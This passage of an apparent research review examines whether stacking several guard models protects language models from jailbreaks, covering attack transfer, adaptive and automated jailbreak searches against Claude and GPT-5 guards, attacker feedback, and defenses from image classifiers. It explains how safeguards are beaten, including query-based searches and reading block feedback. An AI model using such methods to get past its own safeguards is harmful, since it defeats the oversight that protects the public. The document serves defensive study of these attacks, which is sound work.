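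Young's results also show that the guards' errors overlap. At least seven of the ten guards misclassified each of 291 prompts. Independent errors at the same individual rates would have produced only about 140 such prompts. Most of the 291 were role-play jailbreaks or requests presented as research.

Bassani and Sanchez (2025), in *On Guardrail Models' Robustness to Mutations and Adversarial Attacks*, tested fifteen guards on 100 plainly dangerous requests. The guards missed between 0% and 28% of the original requests, and between 3% and 51% of versions reworded with euphemisms and hints. Premise 1 is thus roughly true for some guards on blunt requests, but indirect language alone can make it fail.

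The researchers also took a published attack that hides requests inside fictional scenes and rewrote its template while keeping the idea. For each guard, they counted a request as missed if any of five versions of the scene got it through. The average miss rate rose from 39% to 82%, and fourteen of the fifteen guards missed more requests than before. Granite Guardian 3 2B's miss rate rose from 0% to 98%. It had also flagged every harmless request placed in the original template, so it had probably learned to recognise the template rather than the harm.

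Bassani and Sanchez tested fifteen guards on 100 dangerous requests written in one simple code. Eleven of the guards missed every request, so a stack of all eleven would have missed them all too. Two others blocked all the dangerous requests, but they also blocked every harmless request in the same code. Such an attack works only if the language model behind the guards can read the code, which many can.

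High individual miss rates limit how many attacks a stack can catch, even if its guards' misses overlap as little as possible. Wang and colleagues ran several guards on the same 600 attacks, each of which spreads a harmful request over a conversation. WildGuard missed 75.7% of them and GuardReasoner, a guard that reasons before its verdict, missed 74.0%, so at least 49.7% must have got past both. Llama 3, the model they protected, refused most of the attacks by itself. The attack success rate was 23% without a guard, 15% with WildGuard and 14% with GuardReasoner.

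## Attackers who can test against the whole stack

Premise 4 of the stacking argument is that the attacker cannot search against the stack itself. If that is false, a low joint miss rate applies only to prompts that nobody adapted to the stack. An attacker who can send prompts to the whole stack and see the results doesn't have to rely on transfer.

### Why low transfer is not enough

Suppose there are 1,000 ways to word a harmful request. Guard A misses 100 of them, guard B misses 100, and five get past both. An attacker who tests only against A and then sends one of A's misses to the pair gets through 5% of the time. Independent guards would share ten misses, so this pair does better than premise 3 requires. But an attacker who can test against the pair needs only one of the five shared misses, and will find one within 996 tries.

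An adaptive attacker can succeed whenever the transfer rate is above zero, given enough tries to find an attack that every guard misses. Extra guards stop this attacker if they leave no such attack or make finding one impractical. Proving that none exists is nearly impossible for text, because the number of possible wordings is practically unlimited.

### Combined image defenses

The same thing happened with real image defenses. In *Adversarial Example Defenses*, He, Wei and colleagues (2017) combined three detectors that other researchers had designed separately to spot altered pictures, and rejected a picture if any of the three flagged it. Attacks built against one detector fooled the other two only 18% and 21% of the time. A developer who saw only those two figures might have expected the combination to work well.

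Combining the three detectors gave little protection. Pictures built to fool all three at once needed alterations about 60% larger than pictures built to fool a classifier with no detectors (0.18 instead of 0.11, measured as the distance between the original and altered pictures), and people still couldn't see the alterations.

He and colleagues also defeated two defenses whose designers had chosen components to cover each other's weaknesses. One of them, feature squeezing, runs the classifier on the original picture, a version with fewer colors and a smoothed version, and rejects the picture if the answers differ too much. On handwritten digits, beating this combination took alterations 23% larger than beating the color reduction alone. On small color photographs, it took smaller alterations than beating the color reduction alone (0.60 versus 0.95). The added check is very unlikely to have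 weakened the defense, because a picture that passes the combined test will usually fool the color check too. The search against the color check alone had probably missed smaller alterations that would have worked. The size of the alterations that a particular attack needs is therefore only an upper limit on what a better attack would need.

These attackers knew the classifier, its weights and every detector, far more than most people attacking a company's guards know. The experiments are also nine years old and used small images, so they are now mainly of historical interest.

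### Twelve defenses for language models

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked twelve defenses for language models. The designers of most of these defenses had reported attack success rates near zero, but attacks adapted to each defense succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve. For example, against a model trained to resist known attacks, 2% of the attacks in a fixed public collection succeeded, compared with 96% of the adaptive ones.

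Four of the twelve were guard models meant to catch prompt injections, which are instructions an attacker hides in material an AI agent will read, such as an email. Attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against three (Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor) and 71% of the time against the fourth, PIGuard. The attacker could see each guard's verdict and confidence score.

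Nasr and colleagues add that stacking detectors doesn't solve the problem, because their attacks also got past several guards in combination. In their main experiments, however, they tested each defense in isolation, so the results are better evidence about single guards than about stacks. Apart from Model Armor, whose design is secret, the guards were small classifiers based on BERT, and larger ones might resist attacks better. The team also gave its attackers plenty of computing power, because it wanted to know whether each defense could fail, not how much computing power an attacker would need.

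Keeping a defense secret helped somewhat. One of the twelve defenses, MELON, runs an agent twice under different instructions and compares its actions. Attacks succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker didn't know how MELON worked and 95% of the time when they knew everything about it.

More than 500 people competing for $20,000 in prizes did better than the automated search. On a selected subset of tasks, they beat every defense, while the search succeeded on 69%. The comparison favors the people, because a task counted as beaten if any one of them succeeded.

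A failed adaptive attack is weaker evidence about a defense than a successful one. The search that got past the seven-safeguard stack around Vicuna only 2% of the time might have done better with more tries or a different method.

### Repeated attempts

If each attempt has a chance p of getting through, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts gets through is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

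If a stack lets through 0.1% of attempts, the chance that all 1,000 attempts fail is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, which leaves the 63% chance of success given earlier. The chance of success is about 10% with 100 attempts and 95% with 3,000.

Adding an independent guard that misses 10% of attacks lowers p to 0.01%. The attacker's chance of success over 1,000 attempts falls from 63% to about 10%, but an attacker who makes ten times as many attempts (10,000) has a 63% chance again. Having to make that many attempts may deter someone typing prompts by hand, but it may matter very little to someone who sends them with a program.

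One person's attempts are seldom independent. They tend to resemble each other and fail for the same reason, so the true chance may well be below 63%. Feedback raises the chance because it lets the attacker learn from each failure.

### What a guard reveals when it blocks

A lock with three dials of ten digits each can take up to 1,000 tries to open if it gives no feedback until all three digits are right. If each dial clicks at its correct digit, 30 tries are enough, because a thief can solve the dials separately and the tries for each dial add up instead of multiplying.

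Attackers can more easily work on one guard at a time if a stack's responses show which guard blocked a prompt, or by how much the prompt failed. A change that gets past one guard may still trigger another, but developers have good reason to hide confidence scores and to give the same refusal whichever layer blocked the prompt. In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) defeated a layered pipeline in 71% of test cases when they could send it queries, and in 33% when they had to transfer attacks from a stand-in.

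Users have to find out whether a request went through, so an attacker learns at least that much from every attempt. Developers can, however, limit how many of these results one person collects. Suppose a company bans an account after ten blocked prompts. If the stack passes 0.1% of independent attempts, each account has about a 1% chance of success, and the attacker needs about 100 accounts for a 63% chance of at least one success. Identity checks would make those accounts harder to get.

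Bans can also affect honest users. At the 0.05% flag rate that Cunningham and colleagues measured on Claude traffic, a business sending 20,000 harmless queries would trigger about ten flags, so a rule that counts blocks regardless of traffic volume would ban good customers. OpenAI uses a milder measure alongside bans. It says its Astra model refuses a broader range of cybersecurity requests from accounts the company considers higher risk.

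None of these limits applies to an attacker who practises on a downloaded guard. Low transfer therefore still matters to a company with strict bans, because the attacker has to do more of the search on the company's own system, where the company can see it.

### Layers as a cost to the attacker

A stack of guards can be worth having even if attacks can beat it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes refusals, blocks and bans as a source of friction. Someone trying to make a biological weapon would probably need tailored help at many steps, so the company worries less about a single answer getting past a single layer. OpenAI also trains the model's refusals and its guards separately, to "decorrelate" them. On this view, the useful measure of a stack is how much time, skill and money an attacker needs to beat it.

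The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, compares two models released six months apart. AISI's experts needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the first model and more than 7 hours in the second. AISI attributes the difference to added layers of safeguards, including guards and safety training. The comparison exaggerates the trend a little, because the experts broke the first model with a trick that was already public and had to invent a new one for the second. Jailbreaks for other kinds of misuse were often much easier to find, some recent models could be broken with basic, widely available jailbreaks, and AISI found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested.

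Anthropic has measured how much effort it takes to get past its guards by paying people to attack successive versions of them. The testers had to get answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Cunningham and colleagues call an attack high-risk if it answered more than five of the eight with at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give.

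| Guards | Test queries | High-risk attacks | Attacks that answered all eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older pair (prompt and response) | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| Two-stage cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
| Cascade with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

The four complete jailbreaks of the older pair took an average of 27 hours to find, and the one complete jailbreak of the exchange classifier took 100 hours. A single guard that reads the prompt and response together seems to have done better than two guards that each read one of them, although it used about 50% more computing power. The amount of the exchange each guard reads may matter more than the number of guards.

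The newest version has the best record, with one high-risk attack in 1,736 hours of testing, but the numbers are too small to rank it confidently. At the exchange classifier's rate, testers would have found one or two such attacks in 198,000 queries. Even at the older pair's rate, there was about a 12% chance that they would find at most one. The two-stage cascade's count of zero covers only the paid program. Experts working outside that program found universal jailbreaks, using automated tools and considerable effort.

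Results from 2026 vary widely between companies. Digital Today reports that AISI's testers broke the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 after about six hours and got dangerous answers to every malicious prompt they had prepared. Penligent, a security company summarising OpenAI's own account, says AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of testing before GPT-5.6 launched, some within hours. OpenAI fixed the specific attacks AISI reported.

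In July, the research organisation FAR.AI estimated the cost of reliably jailbreaking four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were each broken for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were not broken. Strong safeguards can raise the cost of an attack, but they protect the public less if an attacker can switch to a weaker model that is capable enough for the purpose.

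Attackers may need much less effort to get less harmful help than to find a universal jailbreak. *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026) describes covert tests by the US Government Accountability Office, which the office made public in November. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok all refused at first to help with violence or damage to infrastructure, but investigators took less than 12 hours on each platform to get information that the office judged viable for planning an attack.

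### When the attacker is a program

Expert hours are a poor measure of how hard an attack is if a program can do the experts' work. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that searches for universal jailbreaks against two of the hardest targets, the guards on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the guard that checks prompts to GPT-5. The program's only feedback from each query was whether the guard had blocked it.

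The attack succeeded against both Claude and GPT-5, taking about 660,000 queries and $330 for Claude and about 800,000 queries and $210 for GPT-5. The team then asked biology questions that the program hadn't used in its search and graded the answers against a list of technical details. AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reports average scores of 68% for Claude, after some basic improvements to the prompts, and 76% for GPT-5. Claude had scored 0% without the attack. A simple jailbreak that people had found by hand was enough to get past the models' own refusals, so those refusals added little to the cost of the attack.

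Premise 4 is therefore false for these two systems, at least when an attacker can keep sending queries. People had spent about 3,700 hours attacking an earlier version of Anthropic's guards and found only one universal jailbreak, but that didn't show how well the guards would resist a good automated search.

Davies and colleagues attacked Claude's guards in late November 2025, a few days before Anthropic began its month-long trial of the cascade with the probe, so they may have faced an older version. But *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) tested the same kind of attack against Anthropic's latest deployed guard for biology, using 25 harmful prompts on each of three Claude models. Between 92% and 100% of the prompts got past the guard.

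The automated attack also reduced the models' capabilities by less than 5%. To get past the older pair of guards, earlier attackers often had to disguise their requests and the model's answers so heavily that the model performed worse. Cunningham and colleagues found that two such disguises lowered Claude Opus 4's score on a test of difficult science questions from 74% to 49% in one case and 32% in the other.

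Most of the work is in developing the method, which the low running costs don't include. Davies and colleagues spent months on it, and a researcher at a leading AI company needed several weeks to reproduce it even with their help. Anthropic designed its guards mainly to stop less skilled attackers, and the evidence suggests that they still do so fairly well. That protection would weaken considerably if someone released a working program. One search for a universal jailbreak can also serve many users, since people who had no part in the search can use the jailbreak until the company notices.

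Automation also helps defenders. OpenAI uses automated attackers to find weaknesses and train its models against them. It reports that Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in its cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, the attackers adapt to the model's replies, and the model passes only if it gives no harmful help in any of n attempts. This test is a much better guide to premise 4 than a single-attempt success rate. OpenAI reports that Astra, tested without its usual guards, did better than earlier models on this test too.

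A large weakness of the automated search is that it is easy to notice. If a guard blocked half of the 660,000 queries and the company banned each account after 100 blocks, the attacker would go through 3,300 accounts. Davies and colleagues used accounts that the companies had exempted from bans, so their $330 cost doesn't include replacing banned accounts. They recommend monitoring for suspicious patterns across many queries, because improving a guard that judges each exchange separately may not stop this kind of attack. For a company that already has a good guard, such monitoring is probably a better next layer than a second guard of the same kind.

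## Defenses tested for reducing transfer

Bans and query limits push attackers to develop attacks on other models and hope they transfer, so a developer who could reduce transfer would gain a good deal. Researchers have tried this mostly on image classifiers, by training a model on attacks built against other models or by training several models to have different weaknesses. A few recent defenses for language models use related ideas. Most of these defenses did well against transferred attacks in their designers' own tests, but much worse against attackers who could work directly on the defended model.

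### Training on other models' attacks

Adversarial training adds altered images, with their correct labels, to a model's training data. Developers usually make these images by attacking the model as it trains. This is slow on large datasets such as ImageNet, so researchers in the 2010s often used faster attacks that change each image in a single step.

*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) showed that training a network on single-step attacks can make it look more robust than it is. An ordinary Inception v3 network mislabelled 69.6% of pictures under a single-step attack built from its own gradient, while a version trained on such attacks mislabelled only 26.6%. But when the attack began with a small random step, the trained version's error rate rose to 64.8%. Training had curved the network's loss so sharply around each picture that the gradient there was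 a poor guide for the attacker, an effect called gradient masking. Masking doesn't stop attacks transferred from another network, because they use that network's gradient. Attacks built on Inception v4 fooled the trained network 36.3% of the time, more often than the direct single-step attack did.

The team's remedy, ensemble adversarial training, takes some of the adversarial images from other, pretrained networks. The network being trained can't weaken those attacks by distorting its own gradient. For each batch, the team chose the source of the adversarial images at random from the network itself and two or three pretrained ones.

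They then tried 20 attacks built on held-out networks, each of which changed each pixel by at most 16 steps out of 256. The table gives error rates in percent.

| Network | Training | No attack | Strongest transferred attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | Ordinary | 22.0 | 51.2 |
| Inception v3 | Its own attacks | 22.0 | 40.8 |
| Inception v3 | Its own and two other networks' attacks | 23.6 | 34.0 |
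| Inception ResNet v2 | Ordinary | 19.6 | 44.4 |
| Inception ResNet v2 | Its own attacks | 19.8 | 34.5 |
| Inception ResNet v2 | Its own and two other networks' attacks | 20.2 | 27.0 |

The strongest attack raised Inception ResNet v2's error rate by about 25 percentage points before the new training and by about 7 after it. The new training raised the network's error rate on unaltered images by only 0.6 points. For Inception v3, it took about 1.5 times as many passes through the data as the older method.

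Generating the training attacks from three already trained networks instead of two reduced Inception v3's error rate on transferred attacks only slightly, from 34.0% to 33.4%. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that most of the benefit comes from separating the attacks from the network being trained, and little from using varied sources.

Attackers with direct access could still fool these networks. The attack with the random first step produced error rates similar to those of the network trained only on its own attacks, about 65% for Inception v3. The transfer test was also easier than one would be today, because its strongest attacks were single-step. Multi-step attacks transferred poorly at the time, but researchers have since found some that transfer far better.

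The defense faced a harder test in a public competition in 2017. The team's network came first of 70 entries in the opening round, and the team then released it, so later attackers could inspect it. The final winner used a different method and correctly classified 95.3% of altered pictures on average, but only 11.8% under some attacks. Another entry, which made random changes to each picture before passing it to the team's network, had a lower average but never fell below 53.6%.

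### PubDef's game against public models

*PUBDEF* (Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues, 2023) returned to this idea and designed a defense against a specific attacker, who can download any public model for the same task, run any known attack algorithm on it and send the resulting images to the target. This attacker can't train their own surrogate or improve an attack by querying the target many times. The paper leaves attackers who can do either to other measures, such as secret weights, query limits and monitoring. The defense therefore assumes premise 4 of the stacking argument, and it doesn't cover the automated search that beat Claude's guards with 660,000 queries.

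The team describes the contest as a game in which the attacker chooses a public model and an algorithm, and the defender chooses a classifier. The defender's payoff is the share of altered pictures the classifier labels correctly, and the attacker's payoff is the negative of that share.

In a simple version of the game, the defender trains a separate classifier against each attack and picks one at random for each picture. Suppose there are two attacks, and each classifier gets 95% of pictures right under the attack it trained on and 50% under the other. If the defender flips a coin to choose, the average is 72.5% under either attack. With four public models and one algorithm, the team got 73.0% from the best random choice.

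Training one classifier against all the attacks works much better. The defender minimizes the average over the training pictures of

J(f(x), y) + Σᵢ πᵢ · J(f(x′ᵢ), y).

Here x′ᵢ is the picture as altered by attack i, πᵢ is the probability that the attacker uses that attack, and J is again the loss. With equal probabilities, a single classifier was right on 90.4% to 96.3% of pictures under each of the four attacks. Nobody knows an efficient way to find the best strategies for both sides in this version, so the team uses rules of thumb. Drawing an attack at random at each training step works well.

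The defender also has to choose which public models to train against. Sitawarin and colleagues found that a model's training method mattered more than its design, so they sorted public models into four groups by training method: ordinary training, adversarial training with a limit on the change to each pixel, adversarial training with a limit on the total change to the picture, and training to cope with corrupted pictures. PubDef uses one model from each group, except on ImageNet, where it uses three models because public models trained with a limit on the total change are hard to find.

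The test used 264 attacks, one for each combination of 11 algorithms and 24 public models, under the assumption that the attacker would pick the best one. On ImageNet, PubDef labelled about 62% of pictures correctly under the strongest attack, compared with 36% for the best adversarially trained model of the same design and 0% for an undefended one. On unaltered pictures, PubDef was right 79% of the time, compared with 63% for the adversarially trained model and 80% for the undefended one.

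PubDef was trained on only three of those 264 attacks. It was 71% accurate under the attacks used in training, so the other 261 lowered its accuracy by at most 8 more points. Sitawarin and colleagues suspect that transferable attacks differ from each other in only a few ways, which would make it practical to defend against many of them at once.

However, PubDef requires the defender to know about every relevant group of public models. On the image dataset CIFAR-10, leaving out the source model trained on corrupted images lowered accuracy under attack by 31.7%, and leaving out the one trained against attacks with a limit on total change lowered it by 28.5%. Training on all 24 models instead of four raised accuracy under attack by only about 1% and lowered accuracy on unaltered images by about as much. PubDef might do much worse against attacks built on a public model trained in a new way.

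The team also optimized attacks jointly against four public models, one from each group. PubDef kept 91.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under these attacks, compared with 88.6% under the best single-model attack. Joint attacks have worked much better in other studies. PubDef had trained on models from the same four groups, and the team left more sophisticated ways of combining surrogates for later work.

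A standard attack with direct access to PubDef reduced its accuracy to 0%. An attacker who could see the classifier's confidence scores and make 1,000 queries reduced its accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 96.1% to 8.8%. Under the same attack, the best adversarially trained model was still 67.3% accurate. Adding random noise to PubDef's inputs, a defense others had designed against such queries, raised its accuracy under attack to 79.8% but lowered its accuracy on unaltered pictures to 88.9%. An attacker who knew about the noise might be able to average it out by repeating each query.

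PubDef is also fairly quick to train. If one pass of ordinary adversarial training takes time T, PubDef takes about 16T to prepare its attacks and 0.2T for each pass. Training for 50 passes therefore takes about 26T with PubDef and 50T with ordinary adversarial training. PubDef is faster when training takes more than 20 passes.

### Training the members of an ensemble to differ

PubDef strengthens a single model. Another approach is to accept that each model has weaknesses but try to keep the models from sharing them. Most work on this approach averages the outputs of a group of classifiers, called an ensemble. Such an average, like a vote, is easier to beat than a stack.

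Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, train the members to agree on the right label but disagree about the wrong ones. If two members are each 90% sure that a picture shows a dog, one might divide the other 10% between cat and horse, and the other between ship and lorry. An attack that pushes the first member towards "cat" may then not push the second in the same direction. The method, called ADP, rewards

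α · H + β · log(det(MᵀM)).

Each column of M lists one member's probabilities for the wrong labels, scaled to length 1. With two members, the determinant is 1 − cos²θ, where θ is the angle between their columns. It is 1 when the members assign probability to entirely different wrong labels and 0 when they divide it among the wrong labels in the same proportions. H measures how evenly the ensemble as a whole spreads its probability over the labels, and α and β set the weight of each term.

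ADP can't help two guards that only choose between "allow" and "block". Each input has only one wrong label, so each guard's column of M contains a single number, which scaling turns into 1. The determinant is then always 0, however different the guards are.

On CIFAR-10, Pang and colleagues reported that an ADP ensemble of three networks correctly classified 48.4% of adversarial images under a white-box attack, compared with 23.4% for an ordinary ensemble. The ADP ensemble was also slightly more accurate on unaltered images and took about 10% longer to train.

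A method called GAL instead trains the members so that their gradients point in different directions. *TRS* (2021) describes a method, also called TRS, that encourages different gradients too but adds a preference for smooth models, whose outputs change gradually. Smoothness should help because a gradient describes only the effect of tiny steps. If two models' gradients change abruptly, they may differ at one picture but align further away. TRS applies its penalty to every pair of members, so there are 3 pairs for three members and 28 for eight.

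DVERGE targets shared weaknesses more directly. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *DVERGE*, take a picture of, say, a cat and alter it slightly until one member represents it internally like a dog. The altered picture still looks like a cat to a person, but that member will tend to call it a dog. The team then trains the other members to label it "cat". Member i minimizes

Σⱼ J(fᵢ(x′ⱼ), y), summed over the other members j,

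where x′ⱼ is a picture altered to mislead member j and y is its original label. The members take turns, so each learns to avoid the fragile features that mislead the others. They can still use fragile features of their own, which is why DVERGE loses little accuracy on unaltered pictures.

Yang and colleagues trained three-network ensembles on CIFAR-10 using ADP, GAL or DVERGE, then measured how often a successful attack on one member also fooled another. The rate was 60% to 70% with ADP, more than 80% between two of the three members with GAL, and 3% to 6% with DVERGE. GAL's poor result is less surprising given that attacks transferred between the ImageNet networks of 2016 even though their gradients were almost at right angles.

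An attacker who could inspect only one guard in a stack built like the DVERGE ensemble would rarely get past a second one. This is the strongest evidence that a developer can make premise 2 true by design, at least for small images and small networks. Adding members also made the DVERGE ensemble more robust, though this was less clear for the other methods.

### What later tests found

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) retested ADP and noted that the original attacks had taken only 10 steps, probably too few to find the best alterations. ADP had also scored better than a leading adversarially trained model, which seemed unlikely.

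The new attacks used ADP's own code and weights. Tripling the step size reduced accuracy from 48% to 26%, taking 250 steps reduced it to 10%, and repeating the attack three times on each picture reduced it to 7%. A different method, which starts from a heavily altered picture and works back towards the original, reduced accuracy to 5%, and to 0% after a few repeats. These attacks didn't require much insight into ADP. Most of its apparent robustness had come from stopping the attack too early.

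Two other ensemble defenses did little better. The first trained each member to sort the labels into a different pair of groups, so that the members' combined answers identified the label. Its reported accuracy under attack was 57%. This fell below 20% once the researchers worked around calculations that had made the gradients unreliable, and below 5% once they also targeted each wrong label in turn, repeated each attempt five times and kept any successful alteration found along the way. The second defense took a majority vote among models that stored their numbers at different levels of precision. An attack on the average of their outputs reduced its accuracy to 1.5%.

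*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* includes an exercise for readers that resembles the case of a stack of guard models. It asks them to consider a version of the first of those ensembles that gives an answer only when every part of its code matches and otherwise rejects the image. This version would reject more ordinary images, but the paper doesn't establish whether it would also be harder to attack.

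Yang and colleagues, who designed DVERGE, found that its accuracy remained low under attacks with direct access to the whole ensemble. They expected this because each member still has weaknesses, and such an attacker can look for one picture that exploits several at once. Adding adversarial training made DVERGE more robust to direct attacks but less accurate on unaltered pictures. Against larger direct attacks, the combination was weaker than adversarial training alone. Yang and colleagues suggest that small networks have limited capacity, so learning more robust features leaves less room for different fragile ones.

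The PubDef paper also tested DVERGE and TRS, each combined with adversarial training, against the strongest attack available to someone with public models. The table gives accuracy in percent. CIFAR-100 is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 categories.

| Defense | CIFAR-10, no attack | CIFAR-10, attacked | CIFAR-100, no attack | CIFAR-100, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.3 | 0.0 | 81.5 | 0.0 |
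| Best adversarially trained model | 85.3 | 68.8 | 68.8 | 32.8 |
| DVERGE | 87.6 | 59.6 | 6.3 | 2.1 |
| TRS | 86.9 | 66.7 | 63.9 | 39.1 |
| PubDef | 96.1 | 88.6 | 76.2 | 50.8 |

On CIFAR-10, neither the DVERGE ensemble nor the TRS ensemble withstood transferred attacks as well as the best single model with adversarial training. On CIFAR-100, TRS did better than the single model, but DVERGE, which is hard to train on datasets other than CIFAR-10, failed almost completely. PubDef did much better than all of them, though it was designed to resist transferred attacks.

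DVERGE's low transfer between members didn't make the ensemble especially hard to fool with attacks built on ordinary public models, because such attacks don't have to exploit one member's particular weakness. Testing only whether attacks on one guard get past another would miss this vulnerability, so a developer should also try attacks built on models outside the stack.

Other image defenses have also failed repeatedly. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes how attackers beat ten detection methods in one early study, seven of nine defenses from a 2018 conference in another, and thirteen more in 2020. Adversarial training has held up better, but it reduces accuracy, becomes impractical for large models and doesn't protect against kinds of alteration the model never trained on. According to the same paper, no current defense combines scalability, guarantees and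 practical robustness.

### Moving a language model away from its relatives

If attacks transfer because models represent prompts in similar ways, making one model's representations unusual might protect it. *AnchorRep* applies this idea to language models. It compares the defended model with a fixed second model, the anchor, and trains a small set of extra weights so that the two models arrange harmful prompts differently in their middle layers.

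The measure of similarity, CKA, is 1 when two models place the same prompts in the same positions relative to each other and 0 when the two arrangements are unrelated. Training minimizes

γ · CKA + α · R + β · C + ε · K + δ · L.

R pulls the representations of harmful prompts towards those associated with refusals. C keeps representations close to the original model's, especially for harmless prompts, and K does the same for the model's outputs on harmless prompts. L trains the model on sample refusals if the model refuses poorly. The Greek letters are weights. Training uses only 30 harmful prompts and no jailbreaks, and takes 15 to 30 minutes on one GPU.

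The team tested five models with 2,000 noise-like suffix attacks built on 20 models. With the defense, the success rate on Mistral-7B fell from 36% to 1.1%, and on the other four models it was also between 0% and 1.1%. People reviewed the successful attacks on the defended models and excluded answers that sounded compliant but contained no usable help, such as instructions for an invented device. If they were less strict with the undefended models, the improvement is somewhat smaller than it looks.

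On HarmBench, a separate collection of harmful requests, the attack success rate against Mistral fell from 11.8% to 2.0%, and the rate across all five models fell from 5.3% to 2.7%. If each model counts equally, Mistral accounts for about three quarters of the overall drop, and the average for the other four fell only from about 3.7% to 2.9%.

It is less clear that the attacks fail because the representations are moved apart. The team varied the strength of the repulsion, γ, on Mistral and kept the other weights fixed. The table shows the share of transferred attacks that succeeded and the change in refusals of harmless but suspicious-sounding requests.

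| Strength of repulsion (γ) | Attacks that succeeded (%) | Change in false refusals (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0 | +32.4 |
| 0.18 | 0.0 | +76.4 |
| 0.7 (chosen) | 1.1 | +4.1 |
| 1.4 | 0.5 | +49.0 |

The attacks failed even more reliably when training included no repulsion. The other parts of the training were enough to stop transfer, but they made the model refuse far too many harmless requests. Adding repulsion at the chosen strength kept most of the protection and avoided most of the false refusals. The team also reports that repulsion alone nearly eliminates successful attacks but damages ordinary answers. These results don't show that two models will stop sharing jailbreaks just because their representations differ.

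Suffixes built directly on the defended Mistral also rarely worked, succeeding about 2% of the time. The low transfer therefore supports premise 1 more than premise 2, as it did for the preference-tuned models that resisted the 2023 suffixes.

#### Costs compared with earlier methods

Several earlier defenses also change a model's representations, though they were not designed specifically to stop transfer. *AnchorRep* compares four of them on Llama-3 and Mistral. Circuit Breakers stopped every transferred suffix on Llama-3, but 77% of the model's answers to harmless requests were garbled. Counting refusals would have missed this, because a garbled answer isn't a refusal. The model's refusal rate on harmless requests fell by 49 percentage points.

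On Mistral, Circuit Breakers garbled 22% of such answers. CRL garbled 34% and raised false refusals by 18 points, while RepBend garbled 10% and raised false refusals by 10 points. RMU did little damage but let through 34% of attacks, barely fewer than with no defense. AnchorRep garbled none, but it has an advantage in this comparison because its designers chose its repulsion strength separately for each model.

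AnchorRep's effect on false refusals varied more between models than the Mistral result suggests. On one set of harmless requests, the change in refusal rate ranged from a drop of 8 points on Llama-3 to a rise of 6 points on Vicuna and Qwen. On another set, Vicuna's refusal rate rose 13 points.

#### Attacks with direct access

The team also ran five kinds of attack directly on each of the five defended models. Success rates fell in 21 of the 25 cases and rose in none. Some drops were large, such as 74 points for one automated jailbreak search on Mistral. The attacks had full access to the new weights but were standard ones, so an attack designed around AnchorRep's training objective might do better.

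Two kinds of attack still worked often despite the defense. One changes the numbers that represent each token inside the model, and it succeeded 40% to 88% of the time on the two largest models. An attacker can't type these changes into a chat window, so this attack matters mainly when the attacker has the model's weights. The other attack rewords the request. It succeeded 42% of the time on Llama-3, down from 50% before the defense, and as often as before on Mistral.

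The second weakness is more worrying for guards, because anyone can reword a prompt. AnchorRep's tests covered chat models, but a developer could in principle use one guard as the anchor when training another in the same stack. On this evidence, that might reduce the number of suffixes that fool both guards, but it would probably do less against a well-disguised request.

### Using transfer to catch jailbreaks

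Transfer can also help the defender. In *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026), Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues pass each prompt to a tiny language model, called a draft model, before the main model receives it. The draft model writes 20 answers that users never see. A guard checks each answer together with the prompt, and the system blocks the prompt if the guard marks more than 15% of the answers as unsafe. The guard can therefore check possible harmful answers before the main model writes one.

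The defense can detect a jailbreak that works on the draft model only some of the time. If the jailbreak produces an unsafe answer 30% of the time and the guard recognises all of these, the guard will flag six of 20 drafts on average, twice as many as the threshold allows. Harmless prompts almost never produced an unsafe draft.

The team built jailbreaks against three large models with up to 72 billion parameters and tested them on six small models with 125 million to 1 billion parameters. Noise-like suffixes transferred best, at rates of up to 88% on the smallest models. An automated attack that writes more fluent prompts transferred at a rate of 53% at most, and usually less than 20%.

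Part of this may not be transfer in the usual sense, because a small model with weak safety training might answer a harmful request without any jailbreak. Measuring how much the jailbreak contributes would require giving the draft models the same requests in plain words.

Cai and colleagues used Llama Guard 2 to judge the drafts and compared this with Llama Guard 2 reading the prompt alone. With the better of their two draft models, missed jailbreaks fell by 57% for noise-like suffixes but by only 8% for the fluent attack. Misses were 17% lower on average than when the same guard read the main model's real answer, but the standard deviation was 45%, so the drafts didn't help consistently.

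Detecting an attack took 0.4 to 1.4 seconds, compared with 0.3 to 0.4 seconds for the guard that reads only the prompt. The main model took between about 9 seconds and more than five minutes to finish its answer, depending on the model and attack. Drafts would save less time compared with a guard that reads the answer as the model writes it, as Anthropic's exchange classifier does, because such a guard avoids much of that wait.

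The system allowed 98% of harmless prompts, the same as Llama Guard 2 alone, but a 2% rate of false refusals would be high for a busy service. The prompts were ordinary questions and writing tasks, and the rate would probably be higher for harmless requests that sound harmful.

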